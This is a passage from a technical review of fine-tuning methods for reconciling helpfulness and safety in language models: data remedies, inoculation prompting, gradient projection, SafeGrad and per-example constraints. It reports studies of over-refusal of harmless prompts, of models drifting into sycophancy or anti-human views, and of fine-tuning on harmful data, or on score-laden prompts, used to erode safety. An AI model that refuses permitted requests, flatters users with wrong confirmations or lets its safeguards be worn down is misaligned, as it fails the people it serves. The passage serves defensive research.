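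The method needs about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO, however many datasets there are, and the specialists can train in parallel. The version with adaptive loss weights is inefficient with many datasets because it samples equally from all of them. In a mix of one large harmlessness dataset and ten small coding datasets, only one example in eleven came from the harmlessness data, and the model never got above 90% on ToxiGen. With adaptive sampling, it reached almost 100%. The same approach could work with the SFT loss, but the paper warns that its findings may not transfer.

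### Removing conflicting pairs

Several research groups treat conflicting preferences as harmful and either keep only the response pairs on which the objectives agree or write new responses that satisfy every objective. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* argues that this throws away some of the most informative data.

The argument comes from a method for spending a limited budget on preference labels. For each pair of responses, let *q* be the probability that the current model gives to the first being better, and let *p* be an estimate of the probability that a particular objective favours it. The expected DPO update from that objective's label is proportional to the difference between *q* and *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness. Then *q* always differs from at least one of these by 0.3 or more, so at least one of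 the two labels always gives a nonzero expected update. If *p* were 0.8 for both objectives, the expected update from either label would be zero once *q* reached 0.8.

But an update does not necessarily improve the model. If *q* is 0.5 in the first case, the two expected updates are equal and opposite, and training on both labels with equal weights would cancel them out. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the argument. The researchers trained three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets, using 1,800 labels each time. When they repeated the runs without conflicting pairs, spending the same labeling budget on other pairs, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It fell most on a dataset that combines helpfulness and harmlessness, where 50–60% of the pairs the method normally chose were conflicting.

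Excluding that many pairs also leaves fewer to choose from, and excluding an equal number at random would show how much this matters. Losing these particular pairs is still a plausible reason for the result, because helpfulness and harmlessness mostly conflict when a user asks for something risky. A model that never trains on these pairs gets little guidance on the requests that safety training is meant to address.

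The experiments used DPO and combined gradients with a method designed for conflicting objectives. In SFT, keeping each objective's preferred response would create a label conflict, so a developer can keep the prompt but should choose or write a single response to it.

### Predicting conflict from the data

Before choosing a remedy, a developer might want to know whether two objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez tested two ways to predict this. One is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs for which the better response depends on the objective. The other is the correlation between a reward model's scores on the two objectives, computed over an SFT model's answers to a set of prompts.

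They then used MODPO, a variant of DPO with an adjustable weight for each objective, to train models on helpfulness and one other objective at a time, and checked which weights improved both.

| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 20.2% | Two of five |
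| Brevity (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 77.4% | None |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 18.1% | None |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 16.4% | None |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 19.2% | None |

Both measures worked on HelpSteer. On UltraFeedback, where the ratings come from GPT-4 instead of people, the objectives did not improve together despite their high correlations. The long, repetitive answers described earlier caused part of this failure, since suppressing the repetition raised UltraFeedback scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on average and hardly changed HelpSteer scores.

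The SFT model gave only one answer per prompt, so a high correlation may just mean that some prompts are easier than others for both objectives. A conflict depends on how the scores differ between responses to the same prompt, which the conflict rate measures more directly. The UltraFeedback objectives have a conflict rate similar to that of complexity, where the results were mixed, so their failure is less surprising. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so a few of the results may be due to chance.

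### Responses that suit both kinds of prompt

Gupta and colleagues reduced over-refusal by adding harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, but this made the model somewhat less safe. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the responses as well as the prompts. One language model wrote harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, using people, places and objects from real harmful prompts. A second model judged whether each prompt was unsafe, and the first used those judgments to revise its prompts. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several other models refused it and a final check found it harmless. This produced about 15,000 training prompts and a test set of 1,100 that human annotators checked.

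The training responses have four parts. They distinguish the safe and unsafe ways to read the request, answer the safe version in detail, explain the concerns about the unsafe one, and close with a summary and a caution. The researchers used SFT to train base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The general examples came either from the Tulu 3 data or from OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning problems with long chains of thought. These are the shares of acceptable responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

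| Training data | Harmful prompts (AdvBench, SORRY-Bench) | Harmless lookalikes (OR-Bench, FalseReject) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 100%, 94.7% | 44.6%, 57.4% |
| Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 100%, 95.6% | 64.7%, 98.8% |
| OpenThoughts | 17.1%, 32.9% | 98.3%, 97.3% |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100%, 97.8% | 100%, 100% |

Combined with Tulu 3, FalseReject greatly reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe. The smaller gain on OR-Bench is a better measure of the improvement, because the FalseReject test prompts were made by the same process as the training prompts. The model's score on school mathematics hardly changed with either set of general examples.

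The last row is harder to explain, because all the FalseReject prompts are harmless, yet adding them to a set of reasoning problems made the model respond safely to almost every harmful prompt. The scoring may help explain this. Zhang and colleagues count "safe partial compliance", a response that engages with the request but avoids harmful content, as acceptable for both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave a careful four-part response to any alarming prompt could therefore score close to 100% on every test without being able to tell the two apart.

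That would still be useful. If the right response to a harmful prompt resembles the right response to a harmless prompt that looks like it, spillover between them does much less damage. The improvement then suggests that training on flat refusals and full answers creates more conflict than the objectives require, much as UNIT showed for informative answers and admissions of doubt. But the scores don't measure whether users mind reading about unsafe interpretations of an innocent question. The comparison also changed both the prompts and the form of the responses, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

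OpenAI took a similar approach, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in 2025. Training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while keeping its response safe. The model therefore doesn't have to decide from the prompt alone whether to comply fully or refuse.

### Safety data in the model's own words

In the *Safety Tax* experiments, training a reasoning model on short refusals made it much worse at reasoning. One suspected cause was that the safety examples differed too much from the model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having the model rewrite the examples before training on them.

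The model was asked to rewrite the chain of thought from each example in its own words, then the answer. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, the original text was kept. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters was then trained with SFT on one of three safety datasets, each with about 1,000 examples.

| Safety data | Reasoning accuracy (average of four tests) | Safe responses (average of three tests) |
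|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the safety responses recovered most of the lost reasoning ability on DirectRefusal and over half of it on R1-ACT. Since the prompts and the intended behaviour stayed the same, the original loss came from how training on the safety responses changed weights that reasoning also depends on, not from label conflict.

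Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to the closer match with the model's own writing, but greater variety may matter as much. Every original DirectRefusal example has the same short chain of thought, and R1-ACT uses a fixed three-step structure, so rewriting probably made both more varied. Rewriting helped much less on STAR-1, whose reasoning follows no such template. Having a different model rewrite the examples would separate the two explanations, because it would vary the wording without matching the style.

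In another experiment, the researchers used 600 safety examples throughout and increased the share that had been rewritten from none to all. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. A separate run with 600 unmodified examples reached 16.4%, so results seem to vary a lot between runs, though not enough to explain the gain.

The paper also reports that models whose answers to mathematics problems stayed closer to the starting model's answers kept more of their reasoning ability. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that has become bad at mathematics will write different answers from the starting model, whatever made it worse.

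The method can reduce safety. In a 32-billion-parameter model, rewriting raised reasoning accuracy from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 68.4% before safety training, but safe responses to one set of jailbreaks fell from 91.6% to 82.0%. The smaller model did best when the researchers trained only a low-rank adapter on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples. It gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and reasoned slightly better than the starting model, at 59.2%, so safety training evidently does not have to reduce reasoning ability. An adapter trained on the original examples did not change any of the three safety scores, so the model apparently learned nothing in that run.

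Rewriting takes little compute, since the model only has to generate about 1,000 chains of thought and answers. Safety data also need harmless prompts. After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts, the model answered 81.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. When Xie and colleagues trained it on only ten R1-ACT examples, all with harmful prompts, it answered 43.8%.

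### Putting scores in the prompt

If the data contain two responses to the same request, a developer can remove the label conflict by stating in the prompt which kind of response the model should give. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this by putting scores in the prompt, and it trains with only the SFT loss.

Reward models first score every response in the dataset on each objective. The researchers rescale the scores so that each objective has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then insert each response's scores into its prompt. In the example about cleaning products, the prompt paired with an answer might contain a helpfulness score of 1.2 and a harmlessness score of −0.8, while the same prompt paired with a refusal might contain scores of −1.0 and 1.5. The prompts are no longer identical, so the model can learn both responses. It trains on poor responses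 as well as good ones, so it also learns what low-scoring responses look like.

Few responses in the original data score highly on several objectives, so the model then generates more. For a random set of prompts, the researchers request the highest score on every objective except one, for which they request a random score. They score the new responses and discard any that fall below the 70th percentile on every objective. They then train the model further on the remaining responses and on original examples that pass the same filter.

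When the model is in use, someone chooses a weight for each objective, and a formula converts the weights into scores to include in the prompt. If there are two objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the highest score in the data. An objective with a lower weight gets a score that depends on that weight. For example, a weight of 0.2 gives a score 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest.

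Yang and colleagues compared this method with training a separate RL model for each of five settings of the weights, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The method gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than RL, as measured by the reward models. It took 104 hours of GPU time with one round of generation, while RL took 1,477. In a summarisation task, ordinary SFT on preferred summaries had made the model less faithful to the source, and RL did not fix this. The model with scores in its prompts became faithful again, and its summaries also scored higher on the other reward models.

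These results are consistent with label conflict having limited ordinary SFT, though training with shuffled scores would test this more directly. The approach can't remove a real trade-off. A prompt can request the highest scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but no response to the request for the senator's address would earn both. The paper also acknowledges that malicious users could put scores in the prompt that elicit harmful responses.

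### A small training set for each preference

High reward-model scores can hide poor writing. When Gu and colleagues tested Rewards-in-Context, they classified 42% of its responses as collapsed, meaning that they repeated some phrase of up to four words more than three times or had fewer than five words in total. A long but ordinary answer could also meet the first condition, so the figure may be too high. Their own method, ParetoHqD, gives up on having one model for every preference. It trains a separate model for each setting of the weights, on very little data:

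1. Reward models score every example. The researchers collect the examples on the dataset's Pareto front, set them aside, find the front of what is left, and repeat until they have enough. For eleven settings of the weights, they need at least 550 examples.
2. For each setting, they draw a line from an ideal point, which has the highest score found for every objective, towards a compromise that reflects the weights. They choose the 100 examples closest to this line.
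3. They train a model on these examples with SFT.
4. To reduce overfitting, three of the trained models answer 10,000 further prompts each. One of the three favours the first objective, one the second, and one neither. The researchers filter the new answers as in the first step, and each model trains on the 50 that suit it best.

The line is meant to separate responses that a weighted sum would treat as equal. Suppose harmlessness and helpfulness are each scored from 0 to 10, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The line then runs from (10, 10) through (3, 7). Responses that score (3, 7) and (10, 4) both have a weighted score of 5.8, but the first is on the line and the second is about 5.5 points away from it.

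In Gu and colleagues' tests, ParetoHqD covered a wider range of trade-offs than Rewards-in-Context. Only 7% of its responses collapsed, and it took 56 GPU hours, compared with 132 for Rewards-in-Context. Most of the 56 hours went into generating the extra answers, so adding another setting of the weights takes little extra time.

Gu and colleagues blame the collapsed responses on conflicting patterns in the training data. A comparison using only the first stage of training separates the effect of a small dataset from that of the line:

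| Training data | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.6% |
| Whole dataset | 35.7% |
| 100 examples with the highest weighted scores | 6.7% |
| 100 examples closest to the line | 6.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from training on 100 high-scoring examples. Gu and colleagues criticise weighted scores for mixing conflicting preferences, yet choosing examples by weighted score did nearly as well. A small set may contain fewer conflicts, but it also leaves out many poor responses, so the result is weak evidence about label conflict. The line did help the models cover more trade-offs. When Gu and colleagues built a dataset with a concave front, selection by weighted score took no examples from the concave part.

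### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting also adds information to the training prompt, but the addition is a request for the behaviour the developer doesn't want. The developer removes the request when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. On unrelated prompts, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%.

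Repeating the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of only the Spanish examples produced a model that reliably answered in French when the instruction was absent. Putting a similar instruction in front of the French examples produced a model that answered in Spanish.

The original dataset had a label conflict, because nothing in a mathematics problem indicates whether the answer will be in Spanish or French. The instruction on the Spanish examples supplied that information. The French examples had no instruction, and neither did the test prompts, so a meaningless marker on the Spanish examples might have worked too.

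A second experiment rules out that explanation. Every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and every training prompt contained the Spanish instruction. The data therefore had no conflicting labels and no examples of how to answer without the instruction. When prompted without it, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. This fits the spillover formula, in which the size of an update depends on the model's error. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The instruction reduces the error from 0.99 to 0.05, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the error on capital letters stays large and the model learns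 to use them.

If this is right, an instruction should work only if the model already associates it with the trait. To test this, Tan and colleagues taught a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after this training but not before. This is good evidence that the interference came from updates to shared weights, and that the method reduces it by making those updates smaller.

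The method also works on a more serious problem, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes begin to express anti-human views on unrelated subjects. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A more specific instruction, which described a model whose code often contains subtle errors, also worked, but a near-copy that didn't mention errors failed. The protection is incomplete, because telling the trained model that it writes insecure code could still bring out the broader misbehaviour, even though that statement had not appeared in training.

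### Inoculating only the mixed examples

Inoculating every example has two drawbacks. The unwanted trait can still appear under prompts that don't request it, and the model may learn less of the trait the developer does want. GPT-4.1, for instance, learned capitals less well when trained with the Spanish instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by treating clean examples, which show only the wanted trait, differently from mixed examples, which show both.

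The researchers built six datasets in which only 5% of the examples were clean. In one, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted one was writing in capitals. In others, useful qualities came with harmful medical or financial advice. They put the inoculation instruction in front of the mixed examples only. They repeated the clean examples until these made up 25% of the training data, and paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. They trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters using SFT and low-rank adapters.

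In all six cases, when prompts didn't request the unwanted trait, it appeared less often than after ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples only partly explains these gains, because the results improved less when the researchers repeated them just as often but put the inoculation instruction in front of every example. The clean examples play the same role as harmless lookalikes with answers, since they show the model directly how to behave when nobody asks for the unwanted trait.

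The drawback is that someone has to identify the clean examples. Treating mixed examples as clean made the unwanted trait appear much more often, while inoculating a clean example by mistake did little harm, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure. Repeating the clean set helped even when it was only 1% of the data. Discarding the mixed examples worked worse. Models trained once on the clean 5% alone kept much less of the wanted trait, and training on this set for longer made some of them write badly.

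The trained models still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt explicitly asked for it. To weaken this, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the mixed responses that followed the inoculation instruction with clean ones. This deliberately creates a label conflict, since the same instruction now precedes both kinds of response. As they raised the share of clean responses from 0 to 50%, the unwanted trait appeared less often, roughly in proportion, much as one would expect from the 70/30 example.

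## Remedies that change the training update

A developer can also leave the data alone and change how training combines the gradients of different objectives. If conflicting gradients cause interference, removing the conflicting part of each update should prevent it. Related methods limit how much worse a model may get at one objective while it learns another, or keep its outputs close to those of a frozen copy.

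### Gradient projection

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of its helpfulness and safety losses are (4, 1) and (−1, 1). Their inner product is −3, so they conflict. Ordinary training on both losses moves the weights in the direction opposite to the sum of the gradients, (3, 2). For a small step with learning rate η, this lowers the helpfulness loss by about 14η but raises the safety loss by about η.

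Projection removes the part of the helpfulness gradient $g_h$ that opposes the safety gradient $g_s$:

$$g_h'=g_h-\frac{\langle g_h,g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s$$

Here the result is (4, 1) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (2.5, 2.5), which is perpendicular to the safety gradient. The new sum is (1.5, 3.5), and a step against it lowers the helpfulness loss by 9.5η and the safety loss by 2η. Safety improves as fast as it would from training on safety alone, while helpfulness improves about a third more slowly than before.

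A step can lower both losses even when their gradients conflict, so conflict alone does not prove that the step is harmful. For example, the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) conflict, but a step using their sum, (1, 2), lowers the helpfulness loss by 4η and the safety loss by η. Projection would still change this step, reducing progress on helpfulness and increasing progress on safety.

The projected step (1.5, 3.5) also equals (4, 1) + 2.5 × (−1, 1), so projection has the same effect as raising the weight of the safety loss from 1 to 2.5 for that step. COVER similarly raises the weight of a neglected objective in reinforcement learning. Showing that projection itself helps would require comparing it with a larger fixed weight on safety.

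With Adam, however, the first step would be roughly (1, 1) for both (3, 2) and (1.5, 3.5), so projection would not change it. The safety loss would stay about the same with or without projection.

### SafeGrad

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may include harmful examples. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses projection to keep the model safe. At each step, it computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from a small safety set. If the two conflict, it projects only the customer's gradient, so safety always has priority.

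Other methods prioritize the objectives differently. Gao and colleagues randomly choose which of the two gradients to project. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) protects general abilities during safety training by removing the directions associated with those abilities from each safety gradient.

SafeGrad also replaces the SFT loss on the safety set with a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy:

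$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $p_0$ is the frozen copy's probability for each token. Suppose the frozen copy begins a refusal with "I" 60% of the time and with "Sorry" 40%. If the safety example begins with "I", the SFT loss lowers the model's probability of "Sorry", even though "Sorry" also begins a refusal. The KL divergence starts at zero and affects training only once the model's probabilities have moved away from the frozen copy's.

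In the main experiment, the researchers trained a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. Most taught it to classify film reviews, and the rest were harmful requests with harmful answers. The safety set had 100 examples. The table shows how often the trained model gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts. The last column is the average across five proportions of harmful training data.

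| Training | 5% harmful data | 15% | 25% | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| SFT with the safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

Mixing in safety examples worked only when the data contained few harmful examples, while SafeGrad worked at every level of harmful examples tested. Accuracy on film reviews hardly fell with SafeGrad, so it did not work simply by stopping the model from learning.

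The experiment doesn't show how much of SafeGrad's improvement in safety came from projection. With 20% harmful data, unsafe answers fell from 32.7% with plain mixing to 11.7% with projection and an SFT safety loss, then to 4.4% when the KL divergence replaced that loss. But only one example in eleven in the plain mixture was about safety, whereas SafeGrad uses a batch of safety examples at every step and gives its gradient equal weight. The evidence for the KL divergence is clearer. When SafeGrad was given only ten safety examples, 4.6% of answers were unsafe with the KL divergence, compared with 31.5% with the SFT loss.

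*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) later tested SafeGrad on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and got less favourable results. With SafeGrad, 37.7% of answers were unsafe when 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and 44.5% were when half was. The rate was 35.0% before this fine-tuning and 54.6% after ordinary SFT on the half-harmful data, so SafeGrad prevented only about half of the increase. The two papers used different safety classifiers, so their absolute figures aren't comparable.

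Gradient conflict also doesn't explain all the damage that fine-tuning does to safety. Yi and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients when the customer's data were entirely harmless, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful, and −0.16 when all were. Yet harmless data can still weaken safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) took a model that had refused every harmful request in a test and fine-tuned it on just 100 ordinary instructions. Attacks then succeeded 83.0% of the time when the instructions were chosen at random, and 54.2% when they were the ones whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Conflicts could still have developed later in training, but so much remaining damage suggests that other changes in the weights matter too.

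### Conflict-averse descent

Conflict-averse gradient descent doesn't put one objective permanently above the others. It starts from the weighted sum of the gradients, $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$, and considers all steps within a certain distance of it. From these it picks the step that gives the largest improvement to whichever objective improves least. The result is

$$G=g_0+c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{G_p}{\lVert G_p\rVert},\qquad G_p=\sum_i p_i\,g_i$$

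where *c*, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. The correction weights $p_i$ are non-negative, sum to one, and minimise $\langle G_p,g_0\rangle+c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\lVert G_p\rVert$.

With a helpfulness gradient of (4, 1), a safety gradient of (−1, 1) and equal weights, $g_0$ is (1.5, 1). A step against it lowers the helpfulness loss by 7η but raises the safety loss by 0.5η. If *c* is 0.4, the correction puts all its weight on safety and changes the vector to about (0.99, 1.51). A step against this vector lowers the helpfulness loss by 5.5η and the safety loss by 0.52η.

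Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, found that the correction can override the developer's priorities. In one of their examples, the developer gives two objectives weights of 0.05 and 0.95, but the correction gives them 0.69 and 0.31. The correction points partly against the developer's weighted sum, with a cosine of −0.46. Their method, RACO, caps each correction weight $p_i$ at the developer's weight $w_i$. In this example, the cap changes the correction weights to 0.05 and 0.31 and raises the cosine to 0.98.

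This clipping doesn't work when the correction puts all its weight on one objective, as in the example with (4, 1) and (−1, 1). It makes $G_p$ shorter but doesn't change its direction, and the formula then restores its length, so the step is the same however little the developer values that objective.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the gradients change smoothly and the learning rate is small enough, any point where RACO settles is a critical point of the weighted loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. No small step from such a point can improve every objective to first order. They also prove that with two objectives, clipping never weakens the guaranteed reduction in the weighted loss at each step and often strengthens it.

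Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss also converges to critical points, so the theorem doesn't show that RACO finds better compromises. The guaranteed speed falls as the correction grows. At *c* = 0.8, a setting used in some of the experiments, the bound allows almost three times as many steps as with no correction. The proof also assumes gradients computed on the whole dataset, while the experiments used small batches.

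The researchers tested RACO on preference losses, not plain SFT. They gave each objective its own DPO loss and trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One task was to write summaries that were both good and short. When quality had 80% of the weight, all the methods improved quality on the Llama model, but only RACO improved brevity too.

In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so the two labels disagreed. For each objective, the researchers scored how strongly the model favoured the summary labelled as preferred, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the labels disagree, the two scores for a pair add up to 1, so any rise in the total must come from pairs where the better summary is also the shorter one. RACO evidently learned more from those pairs, but it can't have resolved the disagreements in the others.

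The results on helpfulness and harmlessness were more mixed. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's responses with those of two other methods on four models. RACO won 53% to 77% of the comparisons when helpfulness had 80% of the weight. With equal weights, it won more than half of the comparisons in only five of the eight match-ups.

### Limits on the safety loss

Another approach improves one objective while limiting how much another may get worse. The simplest version adds a penalty to the training loss, usually the average safety loss multiplied by a fixed weight. A constraint instead sets a maximum for the average safety loss, and training adjusts the weight to stay within that limit.

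An average loss can hide failures on individual prompts. Suppose a model gives the right refusal to each of 100 harmful prompts with probability 0.95, and the developer allows the average safety loss to rise by 0.1. All three outcomes below meet that limit exactly.

| Change in safety loss | New refusal probability on the affected prompts | Share of prompts that rise by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
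| All 100 prompts rise by 0.1 | 0.86 | 0% |
| Ten prompts rise by 1 | 0.35 | 10% |
| Four prompts rise by 2.5 | 0.08 | 4% |

A rule that allows at most 5% of prompts to rise by more than 0.1 excludes the second outcome but not the third. Only a limit on every prompt excludes both.

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) set a limit for every training example. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which was helpful but refused nothing, to stay close to its original answers on ordinary instructions. The probability of a refusal also had to stay above one threshold for each harmful prompt and below another for each ordinary one. Each example has its own weight, which rises when the model breaks that example's limit and falls when it meets the limit with room to spare. An optional version allows some violations but penalizes large ones heavily.

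| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0% | 50.0% |
| Looser limit on the average | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| Strict limit on the average | 100.0% | 41.2% |
| Limit on every example | 99.8% | 45.0% |
| Limit on every example, some violations allowed | 73.0% | 46.8% |

Applying the limit to each example preserved about 4 points more of the win rate than applying it to the average, at almost the same refusal rate. The difference was much larger among the 5% of test examples with the largest violations, where the average violation was 0.09 with the per-example limit, 0.31 with the average limit, and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. In the ranking experiments, increasing the fixed penalty or tightening the average limit reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones in place. These results suggest that some of the usual loss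 of helpfulness comes from continuing to train on prompts the model already refuses.

Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit the share of safety examples on which the model gets worse by more than a set amount. Their update rule resembles projection. When the model is exactly at the limit, the rule removes the part of the task gradient that would push the model over it. When the model is well within the limit, the rule lets safety decline a little, and when the model is over the limit, the rule moves it back toward the limit.

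In practice, their experiments tested something closer to a strict average. A simple count of bad examples has no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced it with a sloping function. If Δ is the rise in an example's loss, the main settings give the constraint

$$\text{average of }\max\{1+10(\Delta-0.1),\,0\}\;\le\;0.05$$

The expression in brackets simplifies to max{10Δ, 0}, so the average rise may not exceed 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. This limit excludes all three outcomes in the first table. Improvement on one prompt can't make up for decline on another, but the constraint doesn't separately limit the share of prompts that decline.

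The method kept models about as safe as they had been before fine-tuning, even when half the new data were harmful. The loss in usefulness depended on the task. These are results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on school mathematics with half the examples harmful:

| Training | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (safety-trained model) | 35.0% | 17.0% |
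| Ordinary SFT | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Limit on safety examples getting worse | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Entesari and Fazlyab report that none of the methods they tried combined high accuracy with low harm on this task. As in the *Safety Tax* experiments, the two goals don't strictly conflict, and the tight limit probably explains much of the lost accuracy. Even with only 5% harmful data, the constrained model scored 39.5% in mathematics, compared with 66.5% for ordinary SFT.

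### KL penalties and a small safety set

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared several of these methods when the developer has only a small set of examples of good behaviour. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model misbehave on other subjects too. They wanted the model to learn to give bad medical advice but behave well everywhere else, which is an artificial goal but easy to measure. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect the model's general behaviour.

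Mixing these 300 examples into the training data slightly worsened behaviour on other subjects. Giving them more weight improved that behaviour, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty that kept the model's outputs on the examples close to those of the starting model gave a better trade-off between the two objectives. DPO with pairs of good and bad answers did too, although the bad answers provided information that the simple mixture lacked. Every method still lost some performance on one objective as it improved the other.

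The KL penalty may have worked better because of the training text. If the example answers came from the starting model, ordinary SFT on them would have the same average gradient as a KL penalty. Answers by another author also push the model toward that author's style. SFT on the starting model's own answers to the same prompts, similar to the rewritten safety examples described earlier, would show how much of the advantage comes from the penalty itself.

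Gradient projection did better in the researchers' second experiment, in which they trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In the training data, some users proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and their answers were always right. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, even about medicine and capital cities. The protective examples showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and willingness to disagree, though the results varied widely across six runs. O-LoRA, which trains each objective in a separate subspace of the weights, did poorly.

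### Dependence on the safety set

All these methods protect only the behaviour that the safety set represents. When Azarbal and colleagues varied the protective examples in the Gemma experiment, only corrections of mistakes about common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers about common divisors.

They also built a simpler test, training a model to name a colour from a pair of coordinates and a trigger word. Further training reversed the colours for trigger words describing positive emotions, and accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding examples with one food word restored the right answers for that word but not for other foods. Adding examples with five words from one category sometimes improved accuracy in other categories too. Words for negative emotions, the closest in meaning to the reversed category, were the hardest to protect.

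Even a limit applied to every training example can fail to hold on new prompts. On one safety dataset, Hounie and colleagues changed how the model scored training examples, but its scores on held-out examples barely moved. They then switched to data on which several annotators had agreed unanimously.

With a poor safety set, a constraint can also preserve bad behaviour. Entesari and Fazlyab first trained their models on BeaverTails responses labelled as safe. This made unsafe answers more common in two of the three models, raising the rate from 55.3% to 78.6% in Llama. Their constraint then worked as designed and kept Llama close to that level, at 78% to 79%.

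### Noise and computing cost

Noise in small batches also makes projection less effective. In the earlier example, the noise was three times as long as the true gradient. If a task gradient points directly against the true safety gradient, projection using such a noisy estimate removes only a tenth of the conflict. Noise can also make unrelated gradients appear to conflict. SafeGrad's success may therefore depend less on projection than on adding a safety gradient at every step, since the noise in those gradients tends to cancel out over many batches.

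Constraints have a similar problem. Entesari and Fazlyab used batches of ten safety examples, so one bad example makes up 10% of a batch. Their guarantee that the model stays within its limit assumes exact gradients, and they suggest leaving a margin for sampling error.

Methods that need a separate gradient for each objective also take more computation. SafeGrad's GPU use (memory multiplied by time) was about twice that of ordinary SFT when its safety loss was an SFT loss, and nearly four times when it was the KL divergence, which also requires running the frozen copy. Entesari and Fazlyab's method roughly doubles the time per step. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) avoids the extra computation during training by choosing examples beforehand whose gradients don't conflict.

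Limiting the loss on each example takes less compute because the losses are added together and need only one gradient. Hounie and colleagues store one extra number per example, and training on their ranking task took no longer than usual.

Applying one rule to all the weights may also reduce general ability more than necessary. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) traces most of the general ability lost during safety training to a small group of attention heads. Leaving these heads unchanged preserved more ability without making the model less safe.

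### Why label conflict remains

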